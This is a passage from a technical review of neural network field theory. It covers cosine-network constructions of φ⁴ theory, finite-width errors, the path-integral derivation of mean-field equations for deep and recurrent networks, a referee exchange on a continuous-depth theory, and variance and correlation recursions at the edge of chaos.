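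The new distribution lacks the easy sampling that motivated the programme. One can generate its parameters through a chain of small changes, as in lattice field theory, or draw free networks and weight each one by the exponential. With the second method, the weight of a large region is roughly the product of the weights of its parts, so a few networks dominate the average in a large volume. Demirtas and colleagues say it is unclear whether their φ⁴ network is easy to sample.

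Frank (2026), in *Constructive Neural Network Field Theory*, proves that a construction of this kind converges to the standard φ⁴ theory in two dimensions and a finite volume, whatever the size of λ. Each doubling of the wave number gets its own group of neurons, and the interaction uses f⁴ − 6Df² + 3D² in place of f⁴, where D is the variance of the free field. The −6Df² term cancels the bubble. The convergence holds for almost every draw of the wave numbers and phases, and the cutoff and the width can go to infinity in either order. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that this theory exists, so Frank presents the method as the contribution. The proof requires the width of group j to be at least a constant times (j+1)2^{4j}, which is about 10¹³ times the constant for the tenth doubling, although a narrower network might also work.

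### Every field theory is a network, in a weak sense

In *Universality of Neural Network Field Theory*, Christian Ferko, James Halverson and Aaron Mutchler prove that a field theory has a network description with countably many parameters θ₁, θ₂, and so on if it is a true probability distribution and its fields are tempered distributions. Requiring a true probability distribution excludes theories whose weights e^{−S} are negative or complex. Tempered distributions are objects that may have no value at a point but have well-defined averages against smooth test functions. Fields in two or more dimensions normally have no value at a point. For example, the free field's variance at a point, B, becomes infinite when the cutoff is removed.

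The proof uses the Borel isomorphism theorem from measure theory. For any two uncountable spaces in a broad class, the theorem guarantees a one-to-one matching that preserves, in both directions, the sets to which one can assign probabilities. The class includes the space of tempered distributions and the space of infinite lists of real numbers. One can therefore label every field configuration with a list of numbers, treating the numbers as parameters and the map from lists to fields as the architecture.

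Formally, a single random parameter is enough to reproduce a chosen field theory. One can split the decimal digits of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 into infinitely many infinite sequences. Each sequence gives the digits of a new uniform random number, independent of the others, and suitable functions turn these numbers into random variables with any desired distribution.

The argument works because "neural network" here means any measurable function of random parameters, so it applies equally well to distributions with no connection to physics. It does not show how to construct the architecture, how many operations are needed to evaluate it, or how large the error is when only some of the parameters are kept. Ferko and Mutchler (2026) point out in *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width* that in the one-parameter version, the parameter's infinitely many digits hold an unbounded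 amount of information, and evaluating the network generally takes infinitely many operations.

The universality paper also reports a numerical test on Liouville theory, an interacting two-dimensional theory with an exact formula for its three-point function. The field on a sphere was a sum of spherical harmonics up to order 30, with 960 random coefficients plus one for the constant part. Ten experiments of 50,000 runs each agreed with the formula to within a few per cent, after a fit of one overall factor. Because the harmonics are fixed functions, a physicist would call this network a mode expansion with random coefficients. Harvey (2026), in *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer*, objects that validating the sampling required the known answer, and that such a check is unavailable for the theories one would most like to simulate.

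### What a finite network has to give up

Ferko and Mutchler prove that no network with one hidden layer of finite width can reproduce all the correlation functions of a normal quantum field theory in two or more dimensions. Each neuron computes a function of a·x + b, so it varies only along the direction a, and all its wave vectors lie on one line. N neurons therefore cover only N lines and leave most of the space of wave vectors empty. In a theory whose distant regions are independent, almost every field configuration contains waves from every part of that space. Averaged over the ensemble, a single cosine neuron with a suitable distribution of wave vectors still reproduces the two-point function exactly, but it gets the higher correlation functions wrong.

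Harvey's theorem applies at infinite width too. It concerns reflection positivity, a condition on the correlations between a region and its mirror image that must hold before a Euclidean theory can be continued to a quantum theory. By the theorem, a reflection-positive ensemble in two or more dimensions is trivial if it has finite variance at each point, a continuous two-point function, and full translation and rotation symmetry. In outline, reflection positivity makes the correlation a convex function of distance, while rotation symmetry makes its slope zero at the origin. A convex function with zero slope at the origin cannot decrease, and a correlation cannot rise above its value at zero distance, so the correlation must be constant.

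The cosine network with a cutoff meets all the theorem's other conditions, so it violates reflection positivity at every width. Harvey concludes that the network is most defensible as an effective theory, valid only at distances well above 1/Λ, with finite width treated as a numerical error to be kept below the error from the cutoff. A lattice avoids the theorem by breaking rotation symmetry, and physicists can restore it by shrinking the lattice spacing a, but the cosine networks have no comparable parameter.

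### The cost in neurons and samples

In *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons*, Srimoyee Sen and Varun Vaidya calculated the 1/N errors caused by the φ⁴ network's finite width N, using Halverson's uniform distribution of wave numbers. After renormalisation, the largest error in the two- and four-point functions is of order (Λξ)^d/N, where Λ is the momentum cutoff, ξ is the correlation length and d is the dimension. If Λξ = 100, keeping this error small requires a width well above 10⁴ in two dimensions and 10⁸ in four.

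A second error comes from counting neurons. At finite width, the first-order bubble has a factor 1 − 3/N, because its three pairs of fields must belong to three different neurons. A shift of the mass could absorb two bubbles in a row at second order only if their factor were the square of this, about 1 − 6/N. But two bubbles have five pairs of fields, which gives 1 − 10/N. The mismatch multiplies a quantity that grows with the cutoff, and no choice of m² removes it. Sen and Vaidya therefore call the finite-width corrections non-renormalisable.

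Sen and Vaidya propose a repair that keeps only products of four different neurons in the interaction term. This removes the first-order bubble and many of the other errors, and the amount of computation still grows only in proportion to N. Some cutoff-dependent errors remain at higher orders and in the six-point function. The analysis assumes weak coupling, and they leave open whether a better architecture would behave well at stronger coupling.

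Part of the cost comes from the particular choice of P and A. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory*, studied a family of cosine networks with

P(k) ∝ 1/(k² + m²)^{α+1} and A(k)² ∝ (k² + m²)^α,

times a smooth cutoff. Every α gives the same product and the same theory at infinite width. Halverson's choice corresponds to α = −1. At α = 0 all neurons have the same amplitude, and the propagator itself serves as the density of wave numbers.

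The fourth moment at a single point shows how much this matters. Let Ω_α be the integral of the cutoff function divided by (2π)^d (k² + m²)^{α+1}. If the output weights have a fixed size, as in Zhang's calculation, averaging cos⁴ over the phase gives 3/8, and the ratio of the fourth moment to its Gaussian value is

1 + (1/N)(R/2 − 1), with R = Ω_α Ω_{−α}/Ω₀².

R equals 1 at α = 0 and is larger for every other α. In two dimensions with a Gaussian cutoff at Λ = 100m, R is about 230 at both α = −1 and α = 1.

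| | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of wave numbers below Λ | nearly uniform | ∝ 1/(k² + m²) | ∝ 1/(k² + m²)² |
| Fourth moment at N = 100, relative to Gaussian | 2.14 | 0.995 | 2.14 |
| Four-point function in Zhang's simulations | wrong by orders of magnitude at finite N | smallest uncertainties after extrapolation | correct within large error bars |

The simulations used these values of Λ and d, widths of 30, 50 and 100, and 10⁸ networks at each width. Zhang evaluated the four-point function of the free theory for 50 random arrangements of four points, each at three sizes. A linear fit in 1/N, extrapolated to 1/N = 0, agreed with the exact answer within the uncertainties in all cases. The poor result for α = −1 is consistent with Sen and Vaidya's estimate, since these widths are far below 10⁴. In four dimensions, at distances near 1/m, switching to α = 0 reduces the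 growth of the free-theory error from (Λ/m)⁴ to (Λ/m)².

Extrapolation removes the bias, the error from finite width that averaging over more networks does not reduce. The variance, which comes from averaging over only M networks, remains. For a correlation function of 2n points at a typical distance r, the signal falls roughly as e^{−nmr}, while the fluctuations of the product of fields from one network to the next do not fall. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most about √M e^{−nmr}, so a usable result requires M of order e^{2nmr}. For four points this is about 160,000 networks at r = 3/m and 2 × 10¹⁷ at r = 10/m. No choice of α or N improves on this bound. Lattice simulations have the same problem, so networks offer no advantage here, though Zhang suggests that methods for reducing the noise on lattices may carry over to networks.

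### Architectures designed for physics

Other papers have extended the list of target theories. Frank and Halverson used the two-dimensional free field to compute string amplitudes. *Topological Effects in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) adds topological sectors, which are classes of configurations with no continuous path from one class to another. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) derives Ward identities, which are the relations that a symmetry imposes on correlation functions. It also derives anomalies, which occur when a classical symmetry fails in the quantum theory.

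These results have little bearing on networks used for learning, where practitioners choose the architecture for the task and must derive any field theory from it. The cosine network has a counterpart in machine learning, random Fourier features, which is used to approximate kernels. But here the density of k comes from a particle's propagator, and the symmetries are those of space, which the pixels of an image do not share. The universality theorem covers only random parameters, and Ferko, Halverson and Mutchler leave training to future work. The comparison between values of α is the most transferable result because it concerns how wide a network must be before its kernel describes it well.

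## How is a field theory derived from the hidden layers?

When the hidden layers are the field, the action follows from the layer equation,

h_ℓ = W_ℓ φ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b_ℓ,  h_0 = x.

Segadlo, Epping and colleagues (2021) derived the field theory for discrete layers in *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks*. The derivation needs little more than Gaussian integrals. We consider a single fixed input x and N neurons in every layer.

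### From the layer equation to an action

For given weights and biases the network is deterministic, so only one list of layers h_1, …, h_L is possible. A product of delta functions expresses this:

p(h_1, …, h_L | W, b) = Π_ℓ Π_i δ(h^i_ℓ − Σ_j W^{ij}_ℓ φ(h^j_{ℓ−1}) − b^i_ℓ).

Each delta function is a spike of zero width and area 1, and together they give probability zero to any list that violates the layer equation. The next step is to write each spike as an integral over an extra variable z that runs along the imaginary axis:

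δ(u) = ∫ dz/(2πi) e^{zu}.

There is one z^i_ℓ for every neuron in every layer. The advantage is that the weights now appear only in an exponent, and only linearly. The average over a Gaussian variable w of variance K is then the integral that earlier gave the partition function with a source, ⟨e^{Jw}⟩ = e^{KJ²/2}. For the weight W^{ij}_ℓ the source is −z^i_ℓ φ(h^j_{ℓ−1}) and the variance is σ_w²/N. For the bias b^i_ℓ the source is −z^i_ℓ and the variance is σ_b². Collecting the terms gives

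p(h_1, …, h_L) = ∫ Dz exp{ Σ_ℓ Σ_i [ z^i_ℓ h^i_ℓ + ½ V_ℓ (z^i_ℓ)² ] },

V_ℓ = σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(h^j_{ℓ−1})²,

where Dz stands for the integrals over all the z^i_ℓ. The exponent, with its sign reversed, is the action. V_ℓ is the variance that all neurons in layer ℓ share. The product of z² and φ(h)² is the interaction, and it connects each layer only to the one beneath it.

The integral over z is Gaussian, and doing it gives back N independent Gaussians of variance V_ℓ for each layer, which is the distribution of the h^i_ℓ when the layer below is fixed. The action could therefore be written without z, as a sum of (h^i_ℓ)²/2V_ℓ and a logarithm of V_ℓ, but V_ℓ would then be in a denominator and awkward to expand. With z kept, φ(h)² appears only as a factor.

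The field z is called the "response field" because it can also be used to calculate how averages respond to a change in a pre-activation. Adding a small constant a to the pre-activation of neuron i in layer ℓ adds a term −a z^i_ℓ to the exponent, so multiplying a quantity by −z^i_ℓ before averaging gives the rate at which its average changes with a. For instance, −⟨h^i_ℓ z^i_ℓ⟩ = 1, because the neuron's own pre-activation moves by a. Averages of z alone are zero because the total probability is 1 for every a.

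### Why the neurons decouple

In this action the neurons of a layer affect each other only through the sum in V_ℓ. The remaining step is to make V_ℓ a variable of its own and impose its definition with one more delta function, which brings in a partner variable Ṽ_ℓ:

1 = ∫ dV_ℓ ∫ N dṼ_ℓ/(2πi) exp{ −N Ṽ_ℓ (V_ℓ − σ_b²) + σ_w² Ṽ_ℓ Σ_j φ(h^j_{ℓ−1})² }.

The input already fixes V_1, so only layers 2 to L need this. Now no term in the exponent contains two different neurons. For given values of V and Ṽ, the integral over a layer is a product of N identical integrals over one neuron, or a single such integral raised to the power N. The weight of a set of values V_2, …, V_L and Ṽ_2, …, Ṽ_L is therefore e^{NA}, with

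A = Σ_ℓ { −Ṽ_ℓ (V_ℓ − σ_b²) + ln ⟨exp(σ_w² Ṽ_ℓ φ(h)²)⟩ },

where the average is over one Gaussian variable h of variance V_{ℓ−1}. This result is exact at every width. A problem with N neurons per layer has become one with two numbers per layer, and N appears only as a prefactor.

That prefactor makes large networks easier to analyse. Where A is 0.01 below its peak, the weight is smaller by a factor of e^{−0.01N}, which is 0.37 at N = 100 and 0.00005 at N = 1000. At large N, almost the whole integral therefore comes from very close to the point where all first derivatives of A vanish. Physicists call this point a saddle point because A rises in some directions of the complex plane and falls in others.

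To find it, start at the last layer. V_L appears only in the term −Ṽ_L(V_L − σ_b²), so the derivative with respect to V_L vanishes only if Ṽ_L = 0. Then the logarithm that contains Ṽ_L is zero too, and the same argument gives Ṽ_{L−1} = 0, and so on down to layer 2. The derivatives with respect to Ṽ_ℓ now give

V_ℓ = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h)²⟩, with h Gaussian of variance V_{ℓ−1}.

This is the mean-field equation. An average over a Gaussian variable replaces the sum over the neurons of one network, and the variance of each layer determines the variance of the next.

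The exponent also gives the probability of networks that are not typical. Take φ(h) = h, σ_w = 1, no biases and V_1 = 1. For the second layer A = −Ṽv − ½ ln(1 − 2Ṽ), where v is the value of V_2. At a given v the derivative with respect to Ṽ vanishes at Ṽ = (1 − 1/v)/2, and putting this back gives a weight of

exp{ −(N/2)(v − 1 − ln v) }.

The peak is at v = 1, as the mean-field equation requires. Relative to the peak, a value 20 per cent higher has a weight of 0.41 at N = 100 and 0.00014 at N = 1000. Close to the peak the weight is a Gaussian with variance 2/N, which matches the relative spread of √(2/N) found earlier for the mean square in one network. Probability theorists call the function that multiplies −N a rate function. It is the central object of large deviations theory, which studies the probability that an average is far from its typical value. Van Meegen, Kühn and Helias (2020)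 showed in *Large Deviations Approach to Random Recurrent Neuronal Networks* that for a random recurrent network the rate function and the physicists' effective action are identical.

### A method from the theory of spin glasses

All of these steps originated outside machine learning. Helias and Dahmen (2019), in *Statistical field theory for neural networks*, trace them to research on spin glasses, which are magnets whose atoms interact with random but fixed strengths. The response field comes from work in the 1970s by Martin, Siggia and Rose, De Dominicis, and Janssen, who wanted tools for classical random systems like those that already existed for quantum ones. Haim Sompolinsky and Annette Zippelius then reduced the dynamics of a whole spin glass to those of one spin in a fluctuating field, where the field's statistics must agree with the spin's.

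In 1988 Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers applied the idea to a network of N neurons that all feed into one another:

dh^i/dt = −h^i + Σ_j J^{ij} φ(g h^j).

The couplings J^{ij} are random with variance 1/N, and the gain g sets how steeply a neuron responds. If the couplings were symmetric, with J^{ij} = J^{ji}, the network's dynamics would decrease an energy function until the network came to rest, and equilibrium physics would apply. But J^{ij} and J^{ji} are independent, so there is no such energy function and the activity can continue chaotically forever. The theory therefore has to describe whole histories h(t) instead of resting states.

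The paper was short and left out most of the derivation. According to Helias and Dahmen, many later studies took its final equations as their starting point without going back to their origin. *Functional methods for disordered neural networks* (2016) reconstructed the argument and included noisy neurons. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, finally published their own version, which expands a manuscript they had written in 1988. They cut time into short steps, impose the equation at each step with delta functions and response fields, average over the couplings, and introduce the auxiliary field C(t,t′) = (1/N) Σ_i φ(g h^i(t)) φ(g h^i(t′)). As in the layered network, N multiplies the exponent, and at the saddle point every neuron obeys

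dh/dt = −h + η(t),  ⟨η(t)η(t′)⟩ = ⟨φ(g h(t)) φ(g h(t′))⟩.

The original network contains no noise. The Gaussian variable η replaces the summed input from all the other neurons, and its correlations must equal those of the activity it produces.

This differs from the textbook mean-field theory of a ferromagnet, which, as Helias and Dahmen point out, replaces each spin by its average and ignores fluctuations. In the spin-glass version, only the auxiliary field is fixed at its most likely value, and the individual neurons still fluctuate. Similarly, in the layered network, V_ℓ is fixed while each h^i_ℓ remains a Gaussian variable.

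### One weight matrix or many

The auxiliary field of the recurrent network depends on two times, whereas V_ℓ depends on one layer. The reason is that a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. In discrete time it looks like a deep network in which all layers share one matrix W. Write φ_ℓ for the list of activations φ(h_ℓ), and a dot for a sum over neurons. The weight W^{ij} then multiplies a sum over steps, −Σ_ℓ z^i_ℓ φ^j_{ℓ−1}, and the Gaussian average squares this sum:

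(σ_w²/2N) Σ_ℓ Σ_m (z_ℓ·z_m)(φ_{ℓ−1}·φ_{m−1}).

Every pair of steps ℓ and m appears. If each layer has its own weights, the average over W_ℓ involves only layer ℓ, and what remains is

(σ_w²/2N) Σ_ℓ (z_ℓ·z_ℓ)(φ_{ℓ−1}·φ_{ℓ−1}),

which connects adjacent layers and nothing else. Segadlo and colleagues cover both cases with one formula that contains a factor M_{ℓm}. It equals 1 for all pairs in the recurrent network and is zero for ℓ ≠ m in the feedforward one. (The biases follow the same pattern if the recurrent network keeps them fixed in time.) For 30 steps, the recurrent theory has 465 auxiliary variables V_{ℓm} and the feedforward theory has 30.

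At the saddle point, the recurrent network obeys

V_{ℓm} = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h_{ℓ−1}) φ(h_{m−1})⟩,

with the bias term absent for ℓ ≠ m when biases change at every step. The equations for equal times, ℓ = m, contain no unequal-time quantities, so one can solve them separately, and they are the same as for the feedforward network. In the limit of infinite width, the two architectures therefore have the same layer variances.

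Segadlo and colleagues simulated 100 random feedforward networks with 30 hidden layers and 100 random recurrent networks run for 30 steps. Each layer or step had 2,000 ReLU neurons, with σ_w² = 1.6 and σ_b² = 0.2. The variances matched the theory and each other. When the biases were redrawn at every step, different layers of the feedforward networks were uncorrelated, but different steps of the recurrent networks were correlated. For these parameters the variance settles at 1, and solving the equation for V_{ℓm} gives a covariance of 0.47 between recurrent steps far apart in time. The steps are correlated because ReLU activations are never negative, so their mean is positive. Each neuron receives this mean multiplied by the sum of its incoming weights, which is the same at every step and so acts as a permanent bias. With an odd activation function such as tanh, the mean is zero. Segadlo and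 colleagues prove that the correlation between steps then vanishes in the recurrent network too, provided that the input enters only at the first step and there are no fixed biases.

To compare with the Gaussian process limit, one needs more than one input. Run two copies of the network with the same weights on inputs x and x′. The shared weights couple the copies for the same reason that they couple two time steps, and the saddle point gives

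K_{ℓ}(x,x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h) φ(h′)⟩,

where h and h′ are Gaussian with the covariances of layer ℓ − 1. This is the kernel that the central limit theorem gives when one applies it layer by layer. The hidden-layer theory therefore contains the free theory of the output as its leading term, and it extends that theory to depth. It also covers a case in which the simple version of the theorem fails, since with shared weights the terms in a neuron's input are no longer independent of each other. Greg Yang's theorem had already covered many recurrent networks, but without a comparison of the resulting kernels. Segadlo and colleagues conclude that if the output depends on only the last layer or step, the two architectures have the same kernel and, in Bayesian inference with infinitely wide networks, make the same predictions.

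At finite width, recurrent and feedforward networks differ again. Recurrent networks usually approached the Gaussian limit more slowly when the number of steps was large. This is plausible because they have only N² independent weights, compared with about LN² in a feedforward network of depth L. A random deviation in the recurrent matrix W also acts at every step and can build up, while deviations in a feedforward network's separate matrices partly average out.

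### The continuous-depth theory of 2021

Grosvenor and Jefferson started from the recurrent theory in continuous time. Without some optional terms for the data, their equation is

dh/dt = −γh + Wφ(h) + b + noise,

where γ is a rate of decay and the noise has strength κ. A total time T corresponds to γT layers. The saddle point leads to a differential equation for the propagator ⟨h^i(t)h^i(s)⟩. Grosvenor and Jefferson assume that it depends only on the difference τ = t − s, and they replace tanh h by h − h³/3. The solution is

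G(τ) = (κξ/2) e^{−|τ|/ξ} + ξ²σ_b²,  ξ = 1/√(γ² − σ_w²),

except that σ_w² carries a correction factor 1 − 2G(0) from the cubic term. The correlation length ξ becomes infinite when the corrected σ_w² reaches γ². To lowest order this is also where earlier work had located the transition between order and chaos in wide networks.

Most of the physics in the paper comes from a comparison with the O(N) vector model, a standard theory of a field with N components whose action does not change when the components are rotated into each other. Sums over components produce factors of N, so the coupling must shrink as N grows to keep the results finite. Physicists therefore hold the product of N and the squared coupling fixed. They call this product the 't Hooft coupling, after Gerard 't Hooft, who introduced the method for the theory of the strong nuclear force. In a network, each averaged pair of weights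 contributes a factor of σ_w²/N and each free sum over neurons contributes a factor of N, so the quantity held fixed is their product, σ_w².

The analogy is more about this counting than about the symmetry. The action contains Σ_j φ(h^j)², which is invariant under rotations only if φ is linear. For tanh, reordering the neurons or reversing their signs still leaves this sum unchanged, but rotations that mix them do not.

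A referee, Bryan Zaldivar, suggested listing the correspondences in one place, and the published paper has an appendix that does so:

| Network | Field theory | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| width N | size of the internal symmetry group | |
| depth | dimensionless time γT | |
| one layer of neurons | field with N components | |
| σ_w² | 't Hooft coupling | must be below γ² |
| σ_b² | second coupling | σ_b⁴T must be below γ³ |
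| depth divided by width | expansion parameter γT/N | must be small |
| fluctuations between networks | corrections that remain at infinite width | from cactus diagrams |
| finite width | corrections of order γT/N | |
| depth to which a network is trainable | correlation length ξ | infinite at the transition |

The limit on σ_w² means that the expansion works only on the ordered side of the transition and fails at the transition itself.

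How far the table applies to a plain feedforward network is less clear than Grosvenor and Jefferson suggest. They obtain such a network by setting γ = 1 and reading each time step as a layer. With a step of one unit, the old state cancels, leaving h_ℓ = Wφ(h_{ℓ−1}) + b. But their average uses a single W and b for all times, so this is still a recurrent network. If every layer has its own weights and biases, ⟨h^i_ℓ h^i_m⟩ is exactly zero for ℓ ≠ m, because the weights into the later layer have mean zero and are independent of everything before it. Both parts of the formula for G(τ) then vanish at τ ≠ 0. The decaying part is proportional to the external noise κ, which a plain network lacks, and the constant part comes from reusing W and b.

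The equivalence that Segadlo and colleagues found applies to quantities within one layer, such as the variance, but not to the propagator between layers, which affects the last row of the table. In a plain linear network, the difference between the covariance of the signals from two inputs and its final value is multiplied by σ_w² at each layer, so information about the input persists for about 1/ln(1/σ_w²) layers. This depth is 9.5 layers at σ_w² = 0.9, where ξ is 3.2, and 99.5 layers at σ_w² = 0.99, where ξ is 10. Both lengths become infinite at σ_w² = 1, so the correspondence puts the transition in the right place, but ξ is not the depth to which information about the input travels.

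### The exchange with the referee

The paper appeared in *SciPost Physics*, which publishes its referee reports. The longer of the two reports, SciPost's *Article Report* (2021), is by Harold Erbin, who applied the renormalisation group to the output field with Lahoche and Ousmane Samary. Erbin considered the topic important and the calculations clear, but asked for a major revision. Erbin's main complaint was that the paper introduced assumptions one by one as technicalities, and that together they narrowed the general claims of the abstract. In *Response to feedback & suggestions*, Grosvenor and Jefferson agreed to collect the assumptions in an appendix, but defended most of them.

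One such assumption is time-translation symmetry, on which G(τ) depends. Erbin asked what this symmetry could mean for a network, which has a first and a last layer. Grosvenor and Jefferson answered that they describe the bulk of the network, far from both ends, where they expect the symmetry to hold approximately. The mean-field equation shows how deep in the network the bulk begins. In the simulations of Segadlo and colleagues, the variance starts at 3.4 and its distance from the final value of 1 shrinks by 20% per layer, so it is still 1.26 after ten layers. The assumption is weakest for networks near the transition, which are the theory's main concern, because their variance converges more slowly and the bulk begins deeper.

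Erbin was also uneasy about treating the layers as continuous, especially at infinite depth. The reply was that the continuum limit makes sense only for a large number of layers, so a very deep network should make it less worrying. But the field must also change little from one layer to the next, which requires γ times the step to be small. In a plain network this product is 1 and adjacent layers are uncorrelated, so the pre-activations do not vary slowly with depth, even though their variance can.

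The sharpest disagreement was over truncating the Taylor series. Erbin objected that the expansion has no small parameter, so truncating it is inconsistent for most activation functions. Erbin found truncation approximately acceptable for tanh, because its values stay between −1 and 1. Grosvenor and Jefferson replied that the justification is the small size of h, not the bound on tanh. Since h has mean zero and a small two-point function, a few terms suffice for any function that varies little over the typical size of h. One can test this for tanh by computing the average ⟨tanh²h⟩, which enters the mean-field equation. For a Gaussian h of variance Δ, the truncation used in the paper gives ⟨tanh²h⟩ = Δ − 2Δ².

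| Variance Δ | Exact ⟨tanh²h⟩ | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.174 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.274 | 0 |

The reply is right for variances up to about 0.1, a range that includes networks with small biases and σ_w² somewhat below 1. It fails at the transition that the paper gives as the infinite-width prediction, σ_w² ≈ 1.76 at σ_b² = 0.05. The full mean-field equation gives a variance of about 0.57 there, which makes the truncated average of a square negative.

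Erbin's remaining criticism was that the paper contained no numerical tests and no clear application. In the letter with their revision, Grosvenor and Jefferson called tests an important next step but beyond the scope of a theoretical paper, and noted that the textbook by Roberts and Yaida had not printed any either. They named a prediction of the critical point as the main practical benefit. That claim is hard to sustain, because their own discussion section cites experiments with networks of width 784 in which the transition appears at σ_w² ≈ 1.55 instead of 1.76, and reports that none of the corrections they calculated moves the transition. The journal accepted the revised paper three weeks after receiving it.

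## How do variance and correlation pass from layer to layer?

The mean-field equation gives the variance of each layer from the variance of the layer below. Applying it repeatedly, first to one input and then to two, lets us predict how deep a network can be before training fails.

### Averages over networks, neurons and inputs

The literature uses the same words, and sometimes the same letter, for different averages. The layer variance Δ_ℓ = ⟨(h^i_ℓ)²⟩ is the ensemble average at a fixed input. All neurons in a layer have the same distribution, so Δ_ℓ does not depend on i.

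The mean square q_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i (h^i_ℓ)² instead averages over the neurons of a single randomly drawn network, and equals Δ_ℓ exactly only at infinite width. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) uses q for this mean over neurons, while *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the ensemble variance. Both papers work at very large width, where the difference does not matter.

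The correlation c_ℓ involves two inputs, x and x′, sent through the same network:

c_ℓ = ⟨h^i_ℓ(x) h^i_ℓ(x′)⟩ / Δ_ℓ,

if both inputs lead to the same layer variance. It compares one neuron's responses to two inputs, not two neurons' responses to one input. When c_ℓ = 1 the layer responds identically to x and x′, and when c_ℓ = 0 the two responses are unrelated.

For a single input, the remaining two-point function is the neuron propagator:

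⟨h^i_ℓ h^j_m⟩ = Δ_ℓ if i = j and ℓ = m, and 0 otherwise.

The zeros hold at any width, because the weights and bias leading into each neuron have mean zero and are independent of the lower layers and of the other neurons' weights.

The correlation between neurons in different layers is zero because the weights and biases have zero mean. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan attribute it to the freedom to reorder the neurons of each layer separately, but reordering alone would still allow one common non-zero value for all pairs of neurons in two layers. Weights with a non-zero mean can produce such a value.

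Two layers with a zero propagator between them are still dependent, because their squared values are correlated, as they are for two neurons in the same layer. The size of the signal passes from layer to layer, but its sign is randomized again at each layer.

### The recursion for the layer variance

Averaging the earlier formula for one layer over all the layers below it as well gives

Δ_ℓ = σ_b² + σ_w² ⟨φ(h_{ℓ−1})²⟩

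at every width. To turn this into a recursion one needs the distribution of h_{ℓ−1}. If it is Gaussian, then h_{ℓ−1} = √Δ_{ℓ−1} Z with Z a standard normal variable, and

Δ_ℓ = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(√Δ_{ℓ−1} Z)²],

where E is the average over Z. For a fixed input the first layer is exactly Gaussian, which makes the formula exact for Δ_2. From the third layer on it requires infinite width, because at finite width h_{ℓ−1} is a mixture of Gaussians with different variances.

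The standard test case is tanh with σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05. Numerical integration gives the following values for a weak and a strong signal in the first layer:

| Layer | Δ_ℓ, weak start | Δ_ℓ, strong start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both columns approach the fixed point Δ* ≈ 0.57, the value that the recursion leaves unchanged. Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023) report the same value in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*. Near the fixed point, the recursion has a slope of 0.52, so each layer removes about half of the remaining distance. Poole and colleagues compared the recursion with individual tanh networks of 1,000 neurons per layer and found that they agreed well, often converging within four layers.

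Jefferson and Ramakrishnan use a different recursion. To build in the permutation symmetry, they replace φ(h) with h + aφ(h), where a is the lattice spacing. Since h and tanh h have the same sign, the variance in their network grows by at least a factor of σ_w² per layer, so at σ_w² = 1.76 it grows without limit. The numbers in this table therefore describe the plain network, not theirs.

### Two inputs and the slope χ₁

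After ten layers the variance is the same for a weak input as for a strong one, so it no longer contains information about the input. The relation between the responses to different inputs can still contain such information.

Let D_ℓ be the average squared difference between a neuron's responses h and h′ to the two inputs. The bias is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

D_ℓ = σ_w² E[(φ(h) − φ(h′))²],

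with h and h′ taken from layer ℓ − 1. If the responses are close, φ(h′) − φ(h) is approximately φ′(h)(h′ − h), where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. For two nearly identical Gaussian variables, the difference h′ − h is almost independent of h itself, so the average splits into two factors:

D_ℓ = χ₁ D_{ℓ−1},  χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√Δ* Z)²].

Each layer multiplies a small squared distance D_ℓ between the representations of two inputs by χ₁. Once the variance has settled at Δ*, D_ℓ = 2Δ*(1 − c_ℓ), where c_ℓ is the correlation between the two representations, so each layer also multiplies 1 − c_ℓ by χ₁.

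For inputs that are not close, one needs the full map from c_{ℓ−1} to c_ℓ, which is the kernel recursion divided by Δ*:

c_ℓ = (σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(u′)]) / Δ*.

Here u and u′ are Gaussian with variance Δ* and correlation c_{ℓ−1}. The map always has a fixed point at c = 1, because identical inputs give identical responses, and χ₁ is the slope of the map at that point.

For small signals tanh is nearly linear, so χ₁ is σ_w², the factor already found for a linear network. At σ_w² = 0.9, fifty layers reduce the squared distance between two responses to 0.5 per cent of its initial value. The biases keep adding the same random amounts to both responses, so the common part of the signal remains while the difference shrinks. At σ_w² = 1.1, fifty layers would multiply the squared distance by 117, but the growth stops when the signals become large enough for tanh to flatten.

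The condition χ₁ = 1 therefore separates two phases:

- In the ordered phase, χ₁ < 1, nearby inputs converge, and a deep enough tanh network gives almost the same response to every input.
- In the chaotic phase, χ₁ > 1, nearby inputs separate until their correlation reaches a value c* below 1. The network then treats two almost identical inputs in the same way as two quite different ones.

The boundary is called the edge of chaos. For tanh, it is a curve in the plane of σ_w² and σ_b² that starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0.

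In both phases c_ℓ approaches its final value exponentially, as e^{−ℓ/ξ}. The correlation length ξ follows from the slope of the map at that final value:

ξ = −1 / ln(σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(u′)]),

with u and u′ now at the correlation c*. In the ordered phase c* = 1, and the formula reduces to ξ = −1/ln χ₁. Numerical integration for tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 gives:

| | σ_w² = 1 | σ_w² = 1.76 | σ_w² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
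| Final variance Δ* | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.43 |
| Slope χ₁ | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Small squared distance after 20 layers, relative to the start | 0.004 | 1.0 | 45 |
| Final correlation c* | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
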